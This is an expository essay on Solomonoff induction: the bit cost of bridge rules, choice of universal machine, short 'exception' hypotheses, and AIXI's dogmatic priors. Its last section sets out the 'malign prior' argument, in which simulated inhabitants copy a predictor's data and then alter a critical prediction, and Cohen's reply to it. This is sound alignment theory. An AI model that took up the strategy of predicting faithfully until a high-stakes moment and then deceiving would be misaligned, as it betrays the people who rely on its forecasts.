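As in the apricot example, a search rule can't save bits by looking for the percepts themselves. Müller considers a universe so large that random fluctuations sometimes produce a brain in exactly the same state, x, as some observer. A rule could scan this universe until it finds a fluctuation in state x. But the rule would have to contain a complete description of x, so it would be at least about as long as the shortest program for x.

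After finding the register, the bridge rule has to follow it. The Earth moves about 30 kilometres along its orbit every second, so at 25 frames a second, a rule that read the same point in space would miss the register by more than a kilometre at the second frame. The rule could follow the register by tracking a few nuclei in the surrounding metal and reading the field at fixed distances from them. It also has to specify how to find the register's other cells, how much time separates the frames, and which field strengths count as a 1.

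The rest of the input channel adds no length to the bridge rule, which only has to read the last link, because the simulation of the laboratory already includes the lens, the sensor and the cable. The following tally combines the two numbers calculated above with guesses for the other items.

| Part of the bridge rule | Bits |
|---|---|
| One particle among 10⁸⁰ | 266 |
| One nanosecond among 10²⁷ | 90 |
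| Following the register as it moves | 400 (guess) |
| Finding the other cells and timing the frames | 200 (guess) |
| Turning field strengths into 0 or 1 | 300 (guess) |
| Total | about 1,250 |

The guesses could be wrong by a large factor, especially if "follow this piece of metal" is hard to express in terms of quantum fields. The total would have to be fifteen times larger to reach the 19,000 bits allowed for f in the earlier example.

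Quantum randomness seems to raise this modest total. *Information content of the brain* points out that a program for one history would have to list the outcomes of more than 10¹⁰⁰ random events, whereas writing out a brain directly might take about 10²³ bits. A program that simulates every branch of a many-worlds universe doesn't have to list the outcomes, but it must then locate the observer among the branches.

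It doesn't have to identify a complete branch, though. For theories with random laws, Hutter adds a third term to the total, |log₂ P(o)|, where P(o) is the probability the theory gives to the observer's data. This probability sums over everything the observer doesn't see, so an atom that decays in another galaxy adds nothing to the total unless it eventually affects a pixel in the observer's data.

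The branches do add to the total bits needed when the bridge rule gives coordinates. Most possible histories of the universe have no camera at the place where this one is. If only 1 in every 2^1,000 histories has one there, a coordinate rule will lose about 1,000 bits on the first frames, because most of its probability is on histories with something else at those coordinates. After that, nearly all the remaining weight is on histories with a camera in the right place, and the loss stops. A search rule does better here because it can find a camera wherever there is one in a given history.

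### A world and a claw

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a machine running this kind of program. It first builds a world in its working memory, then reaches in with a claw to take one observer's data and print them. The claw represents the bridge rule. Carlsmith discusses this picture because some people use it to conclude that, other things being equal, they should expect to be an observer whose claw takes little code to specify.

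Carlsmith separates two assumptions. The first is that the shortest programs simulate a world and extract data from it. The second is that such a program's text has one part for the world and another for the claw that extracts the data, so that one can hold the world part fixed and compare claws. The second doesn't follow from the first, and he finds it less plausible. He is also wary of the usual argument for the first, which is that physics plus a locator must be shorter than the data written out. That argument covers only the two options that come to mind, and there may be many others.

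In one of his examples, the parts of a program overlap because the claw reuses the text of the world program as a location. Suppose the claw reads the first 266 bits of that text as the number of a particle. The instruction to do so might take 20 bits, so this particle could be specified with 246 fewer bits than its neighbours, for no physical reason. The particle is very unlikely to be in anyone's camera, but the example shows that although a typical place takes log₂ N bits to specify, a few take far fewer.

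The savings from such overlaps are limited. By a standard theorem about description complexity, the shortest program that specifies both S and f has length K(S) + K(f given S), to within a constant that depends on the machine. A program can be much shorter than that only if it leaves out part of the world or part of the rule, as the percept models do.

When several observers have the same data, Solomonoff induction favors those whose locations take fewer digits to specify. Carlsmith imagines identical people in numbered rooms and a claw that finds them by room number. On his example machine, each extra digit divides the weight by three. Room 1 takes one binary digit and room 10 takes four, so someone who can't see the number should think room 1 is 27 times as likely as room 10, though nothing about the people justifies the difference. For rooms 1 and 2 the odds are 3 to 1, so each occupant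 would accept a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2, and together they would lose $40 every time.

For a predictor, the damage is limited. If two identical cameras face the same blank wall and one has an address 10 bits shorter, Solomonoff induction favours the camera with the shorter address by 1,024 to 1. If the predictor's data actually come from the other camera, it loses about 10 bits when someone walks past, and that corrects the mistake. The bet is more serious because the occupants have to decide before any such evidence arrives.

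Carlsmith also asks why he is not a quark. A claw written in the language of physics would more naturally pick out a particle than anything like an observer, which is complicated to define. This is a fair objection to using program length to predict what sort of thing one is. It doesn't apply to a predictor that already has camera data, because programs that read a quark print the wrong bits and lose their weight. But he also thinks that people are close to clueless about which claw is shortest, and this broader complaint does apply to the budget above. The guesses in the table are no better than anyone else's.

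### Whether the cost slows learning

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel regard the added complexity of bridge rules as a serious defect in Solomonoff-style reasoners. They think a bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. People favour simple hypotheses because they expect the world to follow simple laws. But a Cartesian reasoner needs a hypothesis about its own data, and adding a bridge rule means that hypothesis is no longer simple. Kosoy and Appel conclude that there is a gap between the reason for favouring simplicity and what the reasoner does. They propose a formal theory whose hypotheses need no bridge rule.

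Kosoy puts the point more strongly in Daniel Filan's interview *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. She says that physicists describe the world with short, elegant equations about quantum fields, but the translation from those fields to what a camera or an eye will see is "something monstrous".

Whether the bridge rule is longer than the laws of physics depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Hutter estimates that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and conjectures that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. This is between 16,000 and 160,000 bits, so a bridge rule of 1,250 bits would be much shorter than the laws. The rule would be longer if the laws could be compressed to a few hundred bits, or if following a register took tens of thousands. An agent also needs a rule that maps its chosen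 actions to the signals in its motors. But most of what makes the translation look so complicated, such as the optics of the lens or the eye, is part of the simulation rather than the rule.

Kosoy and Appel themselves give the obvious reply, which is that Solomonoff induction counts the bridge rule's length only once. A rule of 1,000 bits adds about 1,000 bits to the bound on total log loss, however long the camera runs. In the earlier comparison, the world program gained 0.08 bits per frame on the percept model, so an extra 1,000 bits of bridge rule would delay the crossover by 12,500 frames, or 8 minutes and 20 seconds. If f took 40,000 bits, as many as the simulated world, the delay would be just under three hours.

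One of Kosoy and Appel's rejoinders is that, for practical algorithms, learning time may grow faster than the length of the hypothesis. Their example is Thompson sampling, a method for multi-armed bandit problems, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts and sees only the payout of the machine just played. In each round, Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and plays the machine that is best if that hypothesis is true. Regret is the reward lost compared with always playing the best machine. They say that, according to a bound by Russo and Van Roy, the number of rounds needed for a given regret guarantee grows as the square of the entropy, a measure of the initial uncertainty.

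The published bound gives a different answer. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, consider problems in which payouts depend linearly on d unknown numbers. They show that expected total regret after T rounds is at most √(HdT/2), where H is the entropy of the best action. Average regret per round is therefore at most ε once T reaches Hd/(2ε²). With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound guarantees this after 50,000 rounds for an entropy of 100 and after 100,000 rounds for an entropy of 200, so the time grows in proportion to the entropy. It would grow as the square only if another quantity, such as d, grew along with the entropy. Doubling both d and the entropy would raise the time from 50,000 rounds to 200,000.

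H measures uncertainty about which action is best, not about the whole hypothesis, so a long bridge rule adds nothing to H if the same action is best under every candidate. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) gives the general form of the bound, √(ΓHT), where Γ, the information ratio, reflects how the algorithm balances immediate reward against learning something useful.

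A camera predictor doesn't face that trade-off, since the next frame arrives whatever it predicted. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) shows that when the observation is the same whichever action the agent takes, the bound no longer depends on the number of actions. Bandit problems are hard because the agent has to choose what to find out, a difficulty unrelated to bridge rules.

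The password game of Kosoy and Appel is a more extreme case. An agent has to enter an n-digit binary password. It receives a reward if the password is right and can try again if it is wrong. The password adds only about n bits to the description of the game, but the time needed to learn it grows as 2ⁿ. With 40 digits and one attempt per second, an agent that tries the passwords in turn needs about 17,000 years on average.

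A predictor watching the same agent would do very well. Suppose the password has two binary digits, all four possibilities are equally likely, and the third attempt succeeds. The predictor gives the first failure a probability of 3/4, the second failure 2/3 and the success 1/2. The product is 1/4, so the total log loss is 2 bits. For a password of n binary digits, the total is n bits, whichever attempt succeeds. For the 40-digit password, that is 40 bits over 17,000 years.

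The game shows that a small prediction loss doesn't guarantee quick success in action. It would be an objection to the length of bridge rules only if learning the rule were like guessing a password, with no sign of progress until every bit was right. But a partly correct model already predicts some pixels of a camera frame better than chance. The rule from actions to motors might be more like a password. If a robot's arm moves only on receiving one exact 40-bit command, the robot faces the password game, but so would any other reasoner that hadn't been told the command.

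Kosoy and Appel also mention computing time, since a longer hypothesis means more candidates to test. There are 2^1,000 strings of 1,000 bits, so this is a strong objection to any practical method that tries bridge rules one at a time, but not to Solomonoff induction as an ideal.

Their most intuitive argument is that a Cartesian robot starts out thinking it about equally plausible that it is a robot or a random clump of dust in outer space, because the two bridge rules are about equally hard to specify. It then needs a lot of data to find out which it is. That does seem like a flaw in how it reasons.

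The first half of this argument is roughly right. Picking out a particle in a dust cloud takes about as many bits as picking out one in a register, and there is far more dust than there are registers. But a small part of the first frame is almost certainly enough data to rule out the dust. Suppose that the camera sends 640 by 480 pixels of 8 bits each, about 2.5 million bits per frame, and that reading dust gives bits as random as coin flips. There are fewer than 2^1,251 bridge rules of up to 1,250 bits. After 1,300 bits of video, the chance that any of the rules pointing at dust still matches is less than one in a hundred trillion. Those 1,300 bits take up 163 pixels, about a quarter of the top row.

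Dust is easy to rule out because it predicts so badly. The bridge rule's length matters more among hypotheses that all predict well, and Kosoy and Appel's argument is stronger there. Evidence that separates such hypotheses may be slow to arrive. Suppose that a false hypothesis has a bridge rule 500 bits shorter than the true one, perhaps because it describes a simulated world where the data is easy to locate, and that both predict the same frames for a year. The false one has 2^500 times as much weight throughout that year. If they then disagree about a single frame, Solomonoff induction is almost certain to predict it incorrectly. In Filan's interview, Kosoy uses a saving of 100 bits, which gives a factor of 2^100.

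The predictor loses about 500 bits on that one frame and the false hypothesis is eliminated, so the total loss stays within the error bound. But an agent might do something irreversible based on that prediction. A more cautious predictor could refuse to answer whenever its remaining hypotheses disagreed, but to avoid this mistake it would have to keep considering hypotheses with only 2^−500 times the weight of the leading one. Pointing out that a bridge rule only has to be encoded once is therefore a good reply to worries about total loss, but it does little to address the risk of a rare, important mistake.

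### How the universal machine changes the price

All these figures assume some ordinary programming language, and a language's basic operations determine what counts as simple in it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, shows how much depends on the choice of language. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. Neth contrasts "natural" universal machines, where the first program is shorter, with "gruesome" ones, where the second is. After seeing ten zeros, a predictor based on a gruesome machine may predict a 1.

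The length of a bridge rule also depends on the choice of universal machine. On a machine with a built-in instruction that means "follow the register in this laboratory and read it", the 1,250-bit rule might take 10 bits. If Cai used a machine on which B's complicated bridge is a single instruction, the bridge would shrink from the earlier figure of 60 bits to a few, and B's lead over A would grow from 17 bits to more than 70. A machine on which A's laws are a single instruction would put A ahead.

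Such an instruction can't shorten any program by much more than about 1,250 bits, because an ordinary machine can define the instruction in that many bits and then run the same program. In effect, the special machine's designer has written the bridge rule in advance and moved its bits from the program to the machine. To do this, the designer must know where the register is.

A built-in instruction of this kind is not a bridge axiom. The machine remains universal, so it can run programs that read other registers, and the data can still lower the weight of the favoured rule. If the designer chose the wrong register, the predictor needs at most a limited number of extra bits to recover, whereas it could not recover from a wrong axiom.

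There is no general limit in the other direction. A universal machine could require a million-bit prefix on any program that follows an object through a simulation, while leaving simple percept models at their usual length. With the earlier advantage of 0.08 bits per frame, the world program would need another 12.5 million frames, or nearly six days of video, to make up the difference. If the prefix were a thousand times longer, it would need about 16 years of video.

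Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually answer that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. Neth gives the theorem behind this answer. If two priors agree about which events have probability zero, each assigns probability one to their predictions converging. Priors based on different universal machines meet this condition, at least once they are adjusted to be proper probabilities. So if the data distinguish A from B, predictions based on any two machines will eventually agree about the colours.

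The theorem doesn't specify when the agreement will occur, however, and it applies only to predictions. If two bridge rules always return the same percepts, the machine's initial relative weighting of them never changes. Neth adds that computable approximations to Solomonoff induction don't always converge with one another. Even the predictions of a predictor someone could build might therefore continue to depend on how long the bridge rule is in that predictor's language.

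## Hypotheses that make the laws depend on what the observer sees

The world program described earlier computes the state S(t), applies the bridge rule f and prints the resulting frame. A slightly longer program could also check each frame and, if it meets some condition, change the laws that govern S from then on. The extra instruction has the form "if the percepts show E, then Y follows". We call this instruction an exception, E its trigger and Y its consequence.

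### A towel over the camera

In an example from Kosoy and Appel, someone throws a towel over the camera and every pixel goes black. In Filan's interview, Kosoy imagines a hypothesis in which physics is normal until that moment, and then the fine-structure constant changes. This constant, about 1/137, sets the strength of electromagnetism. Filan remarks that the new value could even be a simpler number, which would take few bits to specify.

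This hypothesis is physically implausible. A towel over a lens is an arrangement of cotton fibres like any other, and Kosoy and Appel remark that it "should not break physics". But the exception adds very little to the program. If the program stores the current frame in a list and the constant in a variable `a`, the exception in Python could be `if not any(frame):a*=2`, which doubles `a` when every pixel is zero. That is 22 characters, or 176 bits at 8 bits each, and a terser language might need 40 bits.

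The exception is this short because it uses the output of f, which already finds the register, follows it and turns its voltages into pixels. Those steps took about 1,250 bits in the earlier estimate, but the program needs those bits anyway to print the frames.

Kosoy and Appel conclude that agents like AIXI would have "high uncertainty" about what happens after any event that is simple to describe in terms of their percepts. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2025 forum post, calls this the problem of privilege and says such agents give these hypotheses unreasonably high credence. Whether the uncertainty is high depends on the number of bits.

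### How much weight the exceptions carry

A program with a 40-bit exception has 2^−40 times the weight of the same program without it, or about 9 parts in 10^13. The two programs assign the same probability to every percept before E, so this ratio stays the same until E occurs, even after a year of ordinary video.

Many exceptions can share the same trigger. After the blackout, the constant might double, the picture might turn upside down, or the program might print white frames forever. Suppose the trigger takes 20 of the 40 bits and the consequence takes the other 20. The weights of all consequences add up to at most 1, for the same reason that the weights of all programs do. Together, the exceptions with this trigger therefore have at most 2^−20 times the weight of the normal program, or about one part in a million. This bound is about a million times the weight of the single 40-bit exception,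 and it depends only on the length of the trigger.

| Length of trigger | Highest probability that something exceptional follows | Log loss if nothing does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 in 3 | 0.58 bits |
| 5 bits | 1 in 33 | 0.04 bits |
| 10 bits | 1 in 1,025 | 0.001 bits |
| 20 bits | about 1 in a million | about 0.000001 bits |
| 40 bits | about 1 in a trillion | about 10^−12 bits |

One event can also satisfy several triggers. In a black frame, for example, every pixel is zero, all pixels are equal, and the frame may be the darkest so far. Ten separate triggers of 20 bits each would raise the probability to about 1 in 100,000.

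So "high uncertainty" doesn't follow for exceptions of ordinary length. For the probability to reach 1%, a single trigger would have to take six bits or fewer, and at most 64 triggers can be that short. In most programming languages, six bits are too few to encode one character. But a language's designer can make any particular trigger that short. On one of Neth's "gruesome" machines, the most basic instruction for running a simulation might include "until the view goes black", so a program would have to be longer to leave it out.

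These sums count only programs made by adding an exception to the correct program. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives a bound that covers every program. If the nth item is certain, the mixture's probability for a wrong value lies between 2^−K(n) and 2^(2L − K(n)), up to constant factors, where L is the length of the shortest program for the data so far. For an endless string of 1s, L is tiny and the two limits are close. For a laboratory video with a 60,000-bit program, the upper limit is 2^120,000 divided by a much smaller number, which is far above 1 and so guarantees nothing. Other kinds of program could therefore add to the risk, and the most worrying are those in which somebody inside the simulated world chooses what to print.

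### What an uneventful blackout rules out

Suppose the towel lands and nothing strange happens. This eliminates every exception that predicted something else for the first blackout, including those that applied to all blackouts. For the laboratory camera, most of this elimination happens on the first evening, when someone turns off the lights. By the time anyone throws a towel, the surviving exceptions need a longer trigger, such as "black before noon" or "black for more than twelve hours".

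An exception can also begin at a later blackout, specified by number. Beginning at the kth instead of the first takes roughly K(k) more bits. Hutter notes that 2^−K(n) is at most 1/n for most numbers n. After 999 uneventful blackouts, the probability that an exception with the 20-bit trigger begins at the thousandth would therefore usually be less than one in a billion.

The word "usually" matters because some large numbers have short descriptions. Hutter calls them magic numbers and gives the example of a predictor that gives doom a higher probability on day 2^20 than on a comparable random day. If specifying day 2^20 takes 10 bits and specifying an ordinary day nearby takes 25, the mixture gives about 33,000 times as much probability to doom on day 2^20. Hutter thinks this is odd but not absurd, since people did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000, and his advice is "to be more prepared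 but not to expect the unexpected". He also points out that the probabilities of failure over all days have a finite sum, so the mixture can't give failure a high probability on too many days.

A few bits are enough to specify the moment of a blackout, as with a magic date. Hutter observes that a predictor with no information about when its sequence began has to average over possible starting dates, which smooths out the peaks at magic dates. This averaging doesn't protect against the blackout trigger, because the black frame is part of the predictor's input.

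An uneventful blackout doesn't always make later ones seem safer. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* that seeing a black raven can lower the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the hypothesis that all ravens are black. To adapt their example to the towel, suppose that half the weight is on a program in which the view never goes dark, a quarter on one in which blackouts are harmless, and a quarter on one in which the second blackout breaks physics. The probability that blackouts never break physics is then 75%. A harmless first blackout eliminates the program with no blackouts, and the probability falls to 50%.

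Leike and Hutter show that if the data come from a computable source that never breaks the rule, the probability of the rule still converges to 1, but more slowly than any computable rate. Some enormous numbers, such as 2^(2^100), have very short descriptions, so a short program can always follow the rule through every test anyone has carried out and break it later. The mixture may therefore assign a probability near 1 to tomorrow's blackout long before it does so to all future blackouts together.

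### The same exception in a physical language

The hypotheses that Kosoy and Appel propose have no bridge rule, so an exception has no list called "frame" to check. It would have to specify, in terms of particles and fields, which lump of matter is the camera's register and which of the register's states count as black. By the earlier estimate, that takes about 1,250 bits, so a 40-bit exception grows to about 1,290 bits and its relative weight falls from 2^−40 to about 2^−1,290. Kosoy and Appel estimate that a physical hypothesis in which the agent sees black forever afterwards is longer by about the length of the agent's source code, which could be 8,000 bits for a program of only one kilobyte.

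Kosoy and Appel's discussion of values shows that short exceptions to physical laws can depend on things other than percepts. Suppose a designer gives an agent a physical hypothesis and a rule that translates physical states into things the agent cares about, such as paperclips. They point out that adding an exception where the fine-structure constant doubles if all the paperclips are red then takes few extra bits. Any translation rule inside a hypothesis lets exceptions refer to its outputs in few bits. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by defining value over computations rather than physical objects.

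A purely physical language also has short triggers for exceptions to the laws. For example, "if the energy density anywhere exceeds 2^300 units" takes few bits when the program already stores the energy density. Physicists do consider exceptions of this kind, since they doubt that the known laws hold at energies far beyond any experiment. The physical language therefore moves the uncertainty to events that are simple to describe in physical terms, where it seems more reasonable.

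### Rare events and actions never tried

For a bare predictor, the bound on total loss again gives good protection. Even if an unlucky choice of machine makes the program with the towel exception 10 bits shorter than the normal one, the predictor loses only about 10 bits when the first towel lands, and that observation rules out the exception. Anyone worried about a particular trigger can test it by covering the lens for a second.

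As before, the bound doesn't protect anyone who acts irreversibly on a rare false forecast. Some triggers, such as a blackout caused by destroying the camera, also can't be tested safely.

Agents have a further problem, because they can avoid the event that would refute the exception. Suppose that AIXI receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each cycle and expects nearly the maximum. Covering the lens would save it one unit of reward, perhaps by protecting the camera from a splash. Under a 20-bit exception, the reward is zero forever after any blackout. The expected loss from covering the lens is then the number of remaining cycles divided by 2^20, so it exceeds one unit if the agent plans more than 1,048,576 cycles ahead. At 25 cycles a second, this threshold is under twelve hours. A 40-bit exception would raise it to about 1,400 years.

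Exceptions that predict a high reward after a blackout take about as many bits as those that predict a low one. If the agent expected a reward of about one half in each cycle, the two kinds would roughly cancel. When it already expects nearly the maximum, the high-reward exceptions can raise its expected reward only slightly, so the low-reward ones dominate. The agent then keeps the lens uncovered, and since no blackout ever occurs to test the exceptions, they keep their weight.

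*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves a formal version of this. For any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), it constructs an environment that gives percepts the same probabilities as the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The mixture is still universal when this environment has about half the total weight. An agent that follows the policy never sees evidence for or against this environment, so the environment's probability never changes. The paper calls such a weighting a dogmatic prior.

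According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy whose rewards stay bounded away from zero. In a bandit problem, it can keep AIXI on any machine that gives some reward, however good the others are. In a prediction task, it can make AIXI predict only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

These priors are deliberately bad, and a 40-bit exception in an ordinary language has far less than half the weight. But the theorem shows that universality alone doesn't protect an agent from an exception it never tests. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests adding exploration, for example with Thompson sampling. An agent that explores will eventually cover the lens and learn that the threat was empty. This remedy works well when the action is as harmless as covering a lens with a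 towel, but poorly when the action can't be undone, because exploring would trigger any threat that is real.

### Whether the inductor is egocentric

Bensinger argues more broadly that Solomonoff induction looks for a universe with laws specially suited to producing the inductor's data. He says a better reasoner would look for the simplest lawful universe in which ordinary events happen to produce such data.

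Putting a towel over the laboratory's first camera is physically the same kind of event as putting one over the second, which faces the door, but the predictor can give very different weights to programs in which these events change physics. Suppose that it receives only the first camera's frames, and that an exception which changes physics when this camera goes black takes 40 bits. An exception triggered by the second camera must also locate the second register, which might take 60 more bits if the first register's position helps. The program with the second camera's exception then has 2^−100 times the weight of the normal program, and the program with the first camera's exception has about 10^18 times the weight of the program with the second's.

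The predictor also fails to generalize from one camera to the other as a physicist would. If a technician covered the second camera with a towel a thousand times in full view of the first, a physicist would take the trials as evidence about towels and cameras in general. But none of them would count against an exception triggered by the first camera's pixels going black, because those pixels never went black during the trials.

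Bensinger is therefore right about the relative weights of exceptions. But a physical hypothesis can express any exception about the first camera by including a copy of f, which limits the first camera's advantage to about the length of f. Even the more heavily weighted exception has less than a trillionth of the normal program's weight.

The charge is less convincing against the normal program, which applies the same laws to both cameras and selects one only when it prints output. Bensinger's preferred reasoner would also have to select a camera, since physics alone doesn't determine which camera's frames it will receive.

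### Whether existing counts as evidence

Kosoy and Appel also object that a Cartesian reasoner can't learn from theories of its own origin. People count the theory of evolution as more credible because it explains why they exist. They can then use it to predict, for example, that heavy use of antibiotics will make bacteria resistant. Kosoy and Appel argue that a Cartesian reasoner treats its own existence as an axiom and so has nothing to explain. In Filan's interview, Kosoy goes further and says that events before the agent existed are not defined in the Cartesian framework.

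This further claim is too strong, since a program may simulate billions of years before the first frame. A reader makes a similar point in *Solomonoff's solipsism*, a forum discussion, arguing that the models behind predicted sequences need not be sequences themselves. If the camera pointed at fossils and dishes of bacteria, the inductor could find evidence for evolution in the frames and use it to predict antibiotic resistance.

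That leaves the question of whether the observer's existence alone can favour one theory over another. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says it is unclear how a Cartesian agent could use this fact as evidence. For Solomonoff induction, we can calculate the answer. Suppose that two theories have random laws and are equally long. Theory A produces a camera in half of all possible histories, and theory B in one in 2^30. In both cases, the bridge rule searches the history for a camera and prints its frames. If there is no camera, the program prints nothing.

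The arrival of the first percept then favours theory A. A's program assigned probability 1/2 to there being any percepts, while B's assigned 2^−30, so A gains 29 bits on B. The inductor learns something from the observer's existence because a semimeasure can leave some probability for an empty stream.

But a variant of B's program avoids most of this penalty. It generates histories at random until one contains a camera, then continues with that one. If each history is finite, the program can always finish its search. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, A's advantage over B falls from 29 bits to about 19. It would still be about 19 bits if only one in every 2^1,000 of B's histories contained a camera.

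The variant takes the observer's existence for granted, as Kosoy and Appel describe. Their objection is therefore wrong if it means that existence provides no evidence, but they are right that the inductor undervalues this evidence. On these figures, explaining the observer's existence can improve a theory's odds by a factor of at most about 500,000, however improbable the rival theory makes the observer.

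Hutter's treatment of old evidence doesn't remove this limit. The problem of old evidence is how a theory can gain support from facts known before anyone thought of it, as general relativity did from the orbit of Mercury. In Solomonoff induction, a theory's initial weight depends only on its length, so it doesn't matter when anyone thought of it. A theory made to fit the facts has to contain them, which makes it longer. The added length is a strong safeguard when the facts are a long table of planetary positions, but a weak one when the only fact is that a camera exists, because a program can include that fact in about 20 bits.

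## Worlds that would print the observed data on purpose

A program can also depart from the expected frames without containing an exception, if it simulates people who decide what it prints. In a 2016 blog post called *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that such programs probably have most of the weight whenever someone uses Solomonoff induction to make an important decision. "Universal prior" is another name for the mixture, which people who accept his argument call malign.

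### Christiano's argument

A cellular automaton is a simple universe made of a grid of cells that change by fixed local rules, like Cai's tiles. Christiano expects that if such a universe is large and runs long enough, life will appear, and some of it will have goals and gradually take control of much of its surroundings. A program that simulates this universe also needs an output rule, which is a bridge rule for that universe. The rule might print the state of one particular cell at every thousandth step.

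Suppose the inhabitants discover that their physics has a very short description. They can infer that programs which simulate them have a lot of weight in the mixture. They can then list the shortest output rules and take control of the places those rules read. If they copy our laboratory camera's frames into such a place, a program that simulates them and reads that place will print our data. It will predict as well as the correct world program for as long as they keep copying. Just before someone acts on an important prediction, the inhabitants can write something else there. This lets them influence events in our universe even though they could never visit it.

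Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, describes a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could choose what it prints by moving iron. This program has very little weight because its output rule is so long, so a civilization that wanted influence would look for shorter rules. A civilization in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, might take control of the cells near the starting pattern.

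Xu also explains why such a roundabout program could be the shortest. Xu's example is a version of Python in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python's `exec` command runs quoted text as ordinary code, so the shortest way to write almost any long program is to type `exec` the slow way and put everything else in quotes. Similarly, simulating another universe could be the shortest way for a program to output our data, if the data take many bits to specify directly and that universe's inhabitants would find them for reasons of their own.

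### The two programs in bits

The contest is between two sums:

- Camera program = our universe + the rule that finds and reads the camera.
- Inhabitants' program = their universe + the rule that reads a conspicuous place + their willingness to try + their choice of our data.

Willingness adds bits to the program because it has to specify a universe whose inhabitants make the attempt. In Christiano's example, one civilization in a thousand makes it, which adds about 10 bits. The choice of data also adds bits, because the inhabitants have many predictors to influence. They can write a different stream in each of many places, but the program must then specify which place holds ours.

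Xu estimates 6 bytes for the rules of the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for the output rule. For the camera program, we can use the earlier figures of 40,000 bits for our universe and 1,250 for the bridge rule. Suppose the inhabitants divide their effort among universes according to simplicity, so that ours gets a share of 2^−40,000, and that they divide this share equally among a trillion important predictions in our universe.

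| Term | Camera program | Inhabitants' program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of the simulated universe | 40,000 | 112 |
| Output rule | 1,250 | 16 |
| Willingness to try | – | 10 |
| Choosing our universe | – | 40,000 |
| Choosing one prediction in a trillion | – | 40 |
| Total | 41,250 | 40,178 |

The inhabitants' program is shorter by 1,072 bits. The 40,000 bits for our universe appear in both columns and cancel, leaving 1,250 bits for the camera's bridge rule and 178 for the rest of the inhabitants' program. The camera's rule has to describe a register in terms of particles and fields. Inhabitants who have simulated the Earth can recognise a camera, and their knowledge adds no bits to the program because it developed from the starting pattern. In a review posted under Xu's article, Kosoy likewise says that malign hypotheses have the advantage because they need fewer bits for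 their bridge rules.

The inhabitants have one further advantage, which Christiano and Xu call the anthropic update. The inhabitants care only about predictors whose universal machine gives their own universe a short description. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine. By ignoring the rest, the inhabitants can make each remaining predictor's share a million to a billion times as large, which saves 20 to 30 bits.

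With the other terms fixed, the inhabitants win if their universe and output rule together take less than 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes. Xu's central guess is 16 bytes, but he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 reasonable, and at 1,000 bytes the camera program wins by 6,800 bits. The 6-byte Game of Life depends on an unusually compact language. Xu lists other versions of up to 96 bytes, and with the longest of them the inhabitants' lead falls to 352 bits. His main evidence for the 8-byte starting pattern is that 10 live cells are enough for unlimited growth, which is far from showing that such a small pattern can produce a civilization.

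The length of the camera's bridge rule is just as uncertain. If it takes more bits than the laws of physics, as Kosoy and Appel think likely, then it is longer than 16,000 bits even on Hutter's lowest estimate for those laws, and the inhabitants win across Xu's whole range. Xu also points out that a 1,000-byte universe is tiny compared with the megabyte or so of information a predictor would have about its situation. This doesn't help decide the contest, because the camera program has to account for the same megabyte.

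### Whether the inhabitants can find the output rule

Five years after Christiano's post, Michael Cohen argued that the inhabitants could never carry out this plan. He considered Turing machines, simple computers that read and write tapes by following a table of instructions. The inhabitants are patterns on the machine's work tapes. The machine prints on a separate output tape, which it never reads, so nothing the inhabitants can observe depends on what it prints. Even if they learned all of their physics, they would have no evidence about the output rule.

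Cohen's example is a machine with 10 internal states, two work tapes and one input tape. Each tape shows a 0 or a 1, so there are 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 possible situations. In each one, the output rule may print 0, 1 or nothing, which gives 3^80 possible rules, or about 10^38. The inhabitants might discover that internal state 7 organises most of what happens in their world, but state 7 is no more likely than any other to be the one that prints. However intelligent they are, they can't do better than chance at guessing the output rule. He concluded that sensible agents wouldn't pick one rule at random and then act as if they were certain of it.

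Christiano replied that none of the 3^80 rules would print the frames of a camera either. A rule that reads the magnetisation of a hard drive on a moving planet needs many more internal states, so the comparison should be among much longer rules. He supposed, arbitrarily, that a fraction 2^−1,000 of these read a given camera, and that perhaps 2^−600 read the most energetic events in the universe, which an advanced civilization could stage. On those figures, the staged events have 2^400 times as much weight as the camera. The inhabitants can ignore every rule whose output they cannot influence. They can also influence the output of many rules at once by staging collisions, arranging matter in star-sized clumps and building vast numbers of cameras.

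A small example shows where each argument holds. Suppose there are only two output rules, equally likely. One prints what the inhabitants write, and the other swaps the 0s and 1s. The camera's data so far are 0110, and the inhabitants want the predictor to expect a 1 next, so they write 01101. One program prints 01101 and the other prints 10010. Before any data arrive, the two programs together give a 1 a probability of one half in every position, whatever the inhabitants write. Cohen is right about this, and Christiano agrees that nobody can change how often the mixture's sequences begin with a 1. But the data 0110 eliminate the program that swaps the bits, and the remaining program predicts a 1. The inhabitants lost one bit of weight by not knowing the rule, but they kept full control over the prediction that mattered to them.

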